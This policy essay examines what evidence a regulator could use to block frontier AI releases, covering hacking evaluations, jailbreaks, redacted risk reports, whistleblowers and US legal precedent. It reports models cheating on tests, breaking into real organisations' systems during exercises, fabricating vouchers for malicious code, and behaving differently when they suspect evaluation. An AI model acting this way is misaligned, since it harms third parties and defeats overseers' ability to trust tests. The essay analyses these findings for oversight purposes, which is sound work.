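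Defenders of AI licensing have a better precedent in nuclear power, which Mark and Scher also suggest as a model. Nobody could wait thousands of years to see whether buried waste would leak. In the Baltimore Gas case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff identified events that could make a repository fail, estimated how likely each was, and calculated the consequences. At the Supreme Court hearing, counsel said one event was likely to occur only every 25 billion years, and that a slower leak through groundwater would expose people to little more radiation than they already received from nature. The justices accepted a licensing rule based on these estimates, although no one had observed the harm.

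The precedent shows that an agency can lawfully license a technology on the basis of modelled risk, but it is weaker evidence that the agency could model AI risk well. Geologists can measure how fast water moves through the rock around a repository, and engineers can test a valve until it breaks. AI misuse is harder to model because attackers look for weak points and learn from each other's successes. An estimate has to include how many people would attempt an attack, how skilled they are and how much the AI model would help them, and the amount of help can change when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

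## What evidence of danger can an agency have before a release?

Before a release, an agency can get good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, and sometimes a record of it misbehaving in a test. It can rarely get good evidence of how much harm people would do with the model. Evidence that a model is safe is even weaker, because a model that fails a dangerous task may only have needed more time, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

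### What the model can do

AISI measures hacking ability with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

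AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. No earlier model had finished it.

This is good evidence of ability because the model either reaches its target or does not, and another team can repeat the test. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that the simulated network had no active defences. A bank, by contrast, has staff and software watching for intruders. AISI can also have the developer's filters switched off to test the underlying model, so the results may not describe the product customers would get.

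Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores they publish. An agency that wanted to refuse a release would have to do the same, or the developer could argue that the model had only looked up the solution.

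### Whether the safeguards hold

AISI's red team needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding one. These figures give a rough idea of how much work an attacker would need to do. A criminal group could easily spend six hours on the task, though it might not have anyone as skilled as AISI's testers.

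An unsuccessful search for jailbreaks is weak reassurance, since Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within two days of its release. How much a jailbreak unlocks also matters. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets only requests in this margin past the filters, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June was minor.

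Officials cannot treat every jailbreak as a reason to refuse a release because, as Anthropic argued in June, that would halt nearly all new frontier models. Tests of safeguards also go out of date quickly. According to Digital Watch, AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. An agency relying on the six-hour jailbreak therefore could not have answered a claim that OpenAI had already fixed it.

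### How much the model helps a novice

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring harm, because it compares people who have the model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

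Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but that difference could plausibly have been due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is only mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their best estimate from pooling the tasks was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning AI made people worse, to 2.62. A developer could cite this trial as evidence that its model adds little, but an agency could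 reply that the results don't rule out a doubling.

Results also depend on the task tested. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A chatbot's advice may help more with designing an experiment than with keeping cells alive.

Trials are too slow for most release decisions. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the developers already had newer models. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Evaluators have no settled method for such studies, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

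### What the model has already done in testing

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a fictional target and said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic counts seven runs in all, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

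- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
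- An internal research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.

Incidents like these are not open to the objection that a test was artificial, because the victims were real. But they do not show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. An agency deciding whether to allow Mythos 5.1 would find the 30% rate more useful than the original incident, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

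The models ran without their usual filters, so a developer would reply that customers get a different product. Anthropic found that Fable's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. This is a good answer for a model released to the public with those filters, but a weaker one for Mythos 5, which partners received with fewer safeguards.

The developer's first explanation may also be too favourable to the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures by models that thought they were in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the models had been reckless and had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally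 carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI had an incident of its own in late July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, which led the model to believe there was no permitted way to succeed, but the model also misbehaved in some runs where a permitted way existed.

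An agency could use such records before a release only if somebody had already found them. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after releasing the model in February. It searched about 481 million transcripts to make sure it had missed nothing else. AISI also reported follow-up work on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. It found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

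### Insiders and broken promises

An employee can tell an agency about a problem that the developer has not disclosed. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had complained that the company compressed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities.

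A whistleblower is most useful for telling officials which documents to ask for. The employee may have seen only part of the testing or may have a grudge, and the complaint about GPT-4o concerned how the company tested the model, not what the model could do. Similarly, the tip from Amazon's chief executive in June 2026 gave officials a reason to investigate Fable, but a court reviewing an ordinary regulator's decision would want to know what the investigation found.

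A developer's breach of its own safety policy is easier to prove than harm, because an official can compare the policy with what the company did, as a watchdog group did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But a breach is evidence of danger only if the broken rule was a good one. A company may breach a strict policy by releasing a fairly safe model, and officials will find no breach if the policy is too vague, however dangerous the model is. If agencies refused releases for breaches alone, developers would have a good reason to promise less.

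### Why a passed test is weak proof of safety

Tests often understate what a model can do because they stop too early. Models work through a task by producing tokens (words or pieces of words), and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability by the longest task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, this was about 2 hours when AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours when it allowed 50 million. No model finished the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an agency that used the smaller limit would have concluded that no model could carry it out.

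*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found a similar pattern in software, mathematics and hacking. Newer models usually gained more from a large token allowance, so a fixed limit may underestimate each new generation by more than the last. Extra tokens made little difference on a set of medical questions, however. The paper recommends reporting how the score changes as the allowance grows. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the model's failures are weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve.

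Models can also often tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

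There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research in which models broke rules covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a model may be most suspicious of blatantly dangerous tasks, which it would have refused anyway.

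Testing can also overstate the danger, since a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it attacked real systems. An agency therefore cannot assume that a model will be a little more dangerous in use than in testing.

Lack of time makes both problems worse. The thirteen-day delay to GPT-5.6 was long enough for many automated tests but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may prevent outside evaluators from checking their results properly. Evaluators with little time also make fewer attempts. A model that succeeds at an attack one time in four has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

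Developers may also improve a model after testers have tested it. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and also completed a second range, which no earlier model had done. A safety finding based on the earlier version would have been out of date, even though the product's name had not changed.

Anthropic had more access to its models than any agency and ran hacking tests regularly, yet it says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

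### Compared with what?

Even solid evidence that a model has a dangerous ability doesn't establish its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond existing tools. Developers tend to compare a new model with other public models. The alternative is to compare it with no model, as Hong and colleagues did by giving their control group only the internet.

An agency's case against a release can depend on whether it compares the new model with no AI or with the models already available. In a hypothetical example, 10% of attackers succeed without AI, 30% succeed with the available models, and 32% would succeed with the new one. The new model adds 22 percentage points to the success rate compared with no AI, and 2 compared with the available models.

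If the agency can block only the new model, the relevant figure is 2 points, because attackers will use the others instead. But if every developer makes this argument, ten models in a row could each add 2 points and the agency would never have grounds to stop any of them. An agency setting one rule for all models should also look at the larger figure. It should also distinguish between rivals it could restrict, such as hosted American models, and those it could not, such as models with published weights, which will stay in the baseline whatever officials do.

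Models with published weights are quickly catching up with closed models. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the US government forced Fable offline. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, whereas the gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On these figures, blocking a hosted model would keep its abilities from attackers for less than a year.

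The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software. It may also be longer for the most capable models, since AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. However, rival closed models can arrive sooner than expected. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks.

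### A scale for jailbreaks

The common scale for jailbreak severity that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the June dispute has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
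- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Evaluators add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Evaluators can raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the risk, but they cannot lower it.

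The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Neither side has published a score for Amazon's report. Applying the draft to their public accounts gives roughly this:

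| Criterion | As Anthropic describes the report | As David Sacks, the White House adviser, describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models found the same flaws | High, because the technique opened up Mythos's hacking abilities |
| Breadth | Low, because it found a few minor flaws | Probably high, if it opened up those abilities in general |
| Ease of weaponization | Moderate, because the request was simple but only one result included attack code | High, if the output was close to a usable weapon |
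| Discoverability | High, because the request resembled ordinary debugging | Probably high, because Amazon found it within two days |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides reach very different final levels, but both could accept that the technique was easy to find. Their main dispute on the scale is about capability gain. Officials could test that by using the technique on flaws that Mythos can find and other public models cannot. If Fable found them, Sacks would be right about the danger. If it failed repeatedly, even with a generous token allowance, Anthropic's rating of zero would be much more credible. Nobody has published such a test.

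Some disagreement would remain after the test. An official who thinks that other public models are also too dangerous will not accept them as the baseline. Another might accept a score of zero for capability gain but still raise the level because of what the same vulnerability might allow later. Anthropic also had an interest in a scale on which that zero overrides everything else, though the rule is sensible because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little damage. The draft does not specify the level at which a developer should withdraw a model.

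### What would stand up in court

A judge reviewing an ordinary regulator's refusal would want evidence of danger, unless the statute put the burden of proof on the developer or made poor testing a ground for refusal. From strongest to weakest, the agency could rely on:

1. **Its own tests of the release version, with the safeguards on.** If they showed that users could get dangerous help unavailable elsewhere, the agency would have evidence about the actual product that the developer could check and try to rebut. The developer's best response would be to fix the fault, so this evidence supports a delay better than a permanent refusal.
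2. **A controlled trial showing that the model helps novices do something dangerous.** This would be the most direct evidence of harm, and would come first if an agency could get it in time. A trial of an older model would be easier to obtain but also easier to attack.
3. **Incident records backed by repeated tests.** A real break-in would persuade a judge that the danger was not hypothetical, and the repeated tests would show that it was not a fluke. The agency would still have to explain why the release version's safeguards would not prevent another.
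4. **A capability evaluation with the safeguards off.** This could justify refusing to let a developer publish a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It is much weaker against a hosted service with good filters.
5. **A breach of the developer's safety policy.** If a statute made compliance a condition of release, this would move to the top of the list, because the agency would need only to prove the breach. Without such a statute, the agency would also have to show that the breach made the model dangerous.
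6. **A whistleblower's account without documents.** It could justify a demand for records or a very short delay while officials examined them, but a judge would be unlikely to uphold a refusal based on it alone.

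## What can an agency do when the developer holds the testing records?

An agency can make a developer hand over its testing records if a statute gives the agency that power, and a licensing regulator can refuse a licence when the records are missing. American officials can demand some records under older laws, but no US law routinely requires a frontier developer to show the government its full test results before a release, so officials mostly see what the developer chooses to show them.

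### What the developer controls

Before release, the model is stored on computers that the developer owns or rents, so nobody else can test it without its permission. The developer also picks the tests, keeps the transcripts, writes the internal reports on anything that went wrong, and usually decides when to tell outsiders.

Testing the finished model does not make up for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version, shortly before its release. They could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in that way, because it happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to do this kind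 of embedded work itself.

A developer can mislead without writing anything false by choosing which tests to report. If it runs six biology tests and describes only the four with reassuring results, readers cannot tell that the other two exist. Sometimes a developer releases a model with no public report at all. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, a summary of a model's abilities and limits, despite a commitment to report such information publicly (Ayobami, 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*).

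### Legitimate secrets and convenient ones

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and a list of requests that a filter misses would help people get past it. A rival could save months of work by reading how a competitor trained its model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping some safety information private.

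These are much weaker reasons for keeping a document from a few officials who have security clearances and a legal duty of silence. Some risk remains because agencies get hacked, and an intelligence service might rather use a hacking technique than help fix the weakness it exploits. A developer could reasonably insist that officials read the most dangerous material on its premises. If it refused even that, officials would have some reason to wonder what it was protecting.

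A convenient secret is one that would mainly embarrass the developer or delay its launch, such as a skipped test or a researcher's objection that managers overruled. The same document can contain both convenient and legitimate secrets, so officials cannot just accept or reject a claim that the whole document is confidential. It helps if an outsider can compare the full and public versions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and gave its opinion on whether the cuts were justified (METR, 2026).

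### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR later did a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

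In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and even a safety reason for anyone worried about a race between developers, but the public cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

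METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

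The rounding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it is not evidence that the company lied, but an official who read only that sentence would have been more confident than the company was.

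### An email to a public inbox

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model that was researching Australian health costs got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, according to the government account in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 84 days later.

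The breach seems to have been minor. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's account does not confirm (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

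According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it did not discover the activity until mid-August, when the Hugging Face break-in led it to review earlier training and test runs. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to the same source.

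If OpenAI's account is right, the company did not know about the breach for about two-thirds of the 84 days. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the last four weeks. To shorten the first eight weeks, a law would have had to require OpenAI to search its transcripts for problems.

### What California lets a developer redact

Under SB 53, a developer may cut material from its published safety documents if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions.

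Keeping the full text is useful because California's Attorney General can subpoena it during an investigation. But investigations are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that described 1.97 as "not yet 2" would probably qualify for the exception.

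Large developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can keep these summaries confidential, which gives developers less reason to withhold information, but the developers still write them. Ziosi says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will have to rely more on what developers report than on its own checks.

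### When disclosure becomes a taking

A developer might argue that a law forcing it to reveal test data takes its property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the EPA to register its pesticides. The EPA could use the data to assess competitors' applications and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes them.

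Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto could expect the government to honour that. In 1978 Congress changed the statute so that applicants knew how the EPA might use and publish their data. A company that applied after that had accepted those terms and could not claim that such use or publication was a taking. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but not a court order to stop the EPA.

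Congress could use the same approach for AI by stating in advance which test results an agency will publish, but the approach has limits. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited the Monsanto case to defend a scheme that made growers give up part of their raisin crop. Chief Justice John Roberts replied, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." An AI model that can break into a bank is more like the pesticide. However, a product's danger does not guarantee that a disclosure law will survive. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish cigarette makers' secret ingredients.

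Confidential review avoids most of this problem, because a trade secret keeps its value after an inspector sees it, as long as competitors don't learn it. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. A law that made developers show their test logs to an agency would therefore be much easier to defend than one that made them publish the logs.

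The United States briefly had such a requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training activities, security measures and red-team test results to the Commerce Department. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, and critics doubted that it gave him this authority. The order did not allow Commerce to stop a release. Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

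### Orders, subpoenas and inspectors

American officials still have some ways to compel disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to answer detailed questions without suspecting it of breaking the law. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Congressional committees can subpoena documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks its members should read METR's full report.

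An FTC order or a subpoena can take weeks or months to produce documents, and the developer can release its model in the meantime. The export-control office has more leverage because, once it requires a licence, it can ask for test records before granting one. But the office would then be blocking the model before it knew whether a block was necessary. The European Commission can demand documents without blocking the model and can fine a provider that withholds them.

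Officials also have to know what to ask for. Ayobami proposes standard reporting forms, audits, and common risk categories and thresholds for all developers. The common thresholds have a precedent in the stress test, which shows whether a bank could survive a recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own scenarios. Afterwards the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, and the banks ran them through their own models. An AI agency that set the tests would stop developers from choosing only flattering ones, but it would need staff who can write good tests. Ayobami concedes that regulators would still depend heavily on the developers' expertise.

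Inspectors on site could notice records that nobody had thought to request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An AI agency would need a statute to do the same, because otherwise a developer could refuse to let its inspectors in.

Such a statute could probably allow inspections on doubt alone. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant, but said the agency could get one without evidence that the business had broken the law if it showed that it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

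### Outside assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic likens them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change, and METR has no authority over Anthropic.

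In September Altman had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe more of the terms of access.

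| Assessor | What it can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with a team of six | Redactions of sensitive information, but not whether METR publishes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with a team of six for four months | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
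| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Which staff take part, any further access, and redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | The largest training run of its kind so far, including records of misbehaviour | Which run METR examines, but not METR's priorities within it |

Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This includes models awaiting release, so Transluce could not publish its results on a new model until after the launch, too late for an agency to block the release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them sooner.

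OpenAI also restricts what assessors can learn from its staff. Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

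Even with these limits, the assessors could be very useful to an agency because they can reveal what OpenAI refused them. Transluce will list its requests for more access and which ones OpenAI declined. Apollo can report that OpenAI would not confirm an employee's account. An official with subpoena power could use those disclosures to decide which records to demand. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could also disclose what they were refused, if their contracts let them.

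### Employees who come forward

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger, but only those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it.

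These rules don't cover an engineer who works on something else and happens to see an alarming test result, though California's general whistleblower law may help. METR's staff at Anthropic probably aren't covered by these rules either, because they are not Anthropic's employees.

Developers also have their own whistleblowing policies. In January, AIWI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. However, a company can change its policy, and employees who could lose their jobs may not want to rely on it.

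### Treating missing records as a reason to refuse

In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated driverless cars, partly because Cruise had withheld information. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

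Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The department said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Its lawyers later concluded that staff had tried to, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. They also concluded that the staff had not pointed out the dragging.

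On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Misrepresentation was itself a ground for suspension, so the department could have acted on it even if Cruise had persuaded officials that the crash was a freak event. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

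Officials could not simply copy this for AI. Cruise needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road, but an American developer doesn't need one to release a model. The DMV also knew that a woman had been injured, and another agency knew what Cruise had left out. If a developer has the only copy of a test log, an agency may never find out that the developer left something out.

A statute could let officials draw conclusions from a developer's refusal to cooperate. The Commerce Department already does this in trade cases. If a foreign company accused of selling goods at unfairly low prices withholds its records, officials can rely on the available facts that are unfavorable to the company.

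A developer's refusal to share testing records is stronger evidence of danger when few developers of safe models would also refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of models are dangerous and 60% of developers with a dangerous model would withhold their records. If 50% of developers with a safe model would also withhold theirs to protect commercial secrets, a refusal raises the chance of danger from 2% to only 2.4%. If the law guaranteed confidentiality and only 5% of developers with a safe model still refused, a refusal would raise it to about 20%. An agency should therefore make sure that records will be kept confidential before it penalises developers for withholding them. It should also demand only records the developer has or could reasonably produce, because otherwise it could block any model by asking for an impossible test.

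### Which remedies need a new law

American agencies can already read what outside assessors publish, accept confidential briefings and use their existing subpoena powers. Developers would only need to change their contracts to give assessors more access and let them brief officials without redactions. A president could again order developers to report test results, but the order would need a firmer legal basis than Biden's had, and the next president could revoke it.

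Congress would need to pass a law to create a lasting duty to report before every release, a right of entry for inspectors, or nationwide protection designed for AI whistleblowers. An agency could refuse a release over missing records only if Congress also created a licence or some other power to block releases. Giving state officials a right to read the unredacted documents would be a smaller step, since California already requires developers to keep them.

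## Should regulators have a statutory power to block, and would it survive in US courts?

Congress could probably pass a law letting regulators block frontier models that US courts would uphold, if the law targeted what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses and gave developers quick access to a judge. A short block that officials must justify is easier to defend than a rule requiring approval for every frontier model, partly because no American agency has the staff to approve models promptly.

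### Blocking a model because of poor testing

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, under rules like those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test large models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Officials could block a model only over those risks, and the law would guard against political favouritism. On 12 June the government forced two Anthropic models offline with none of the protections Amodei had proposed.

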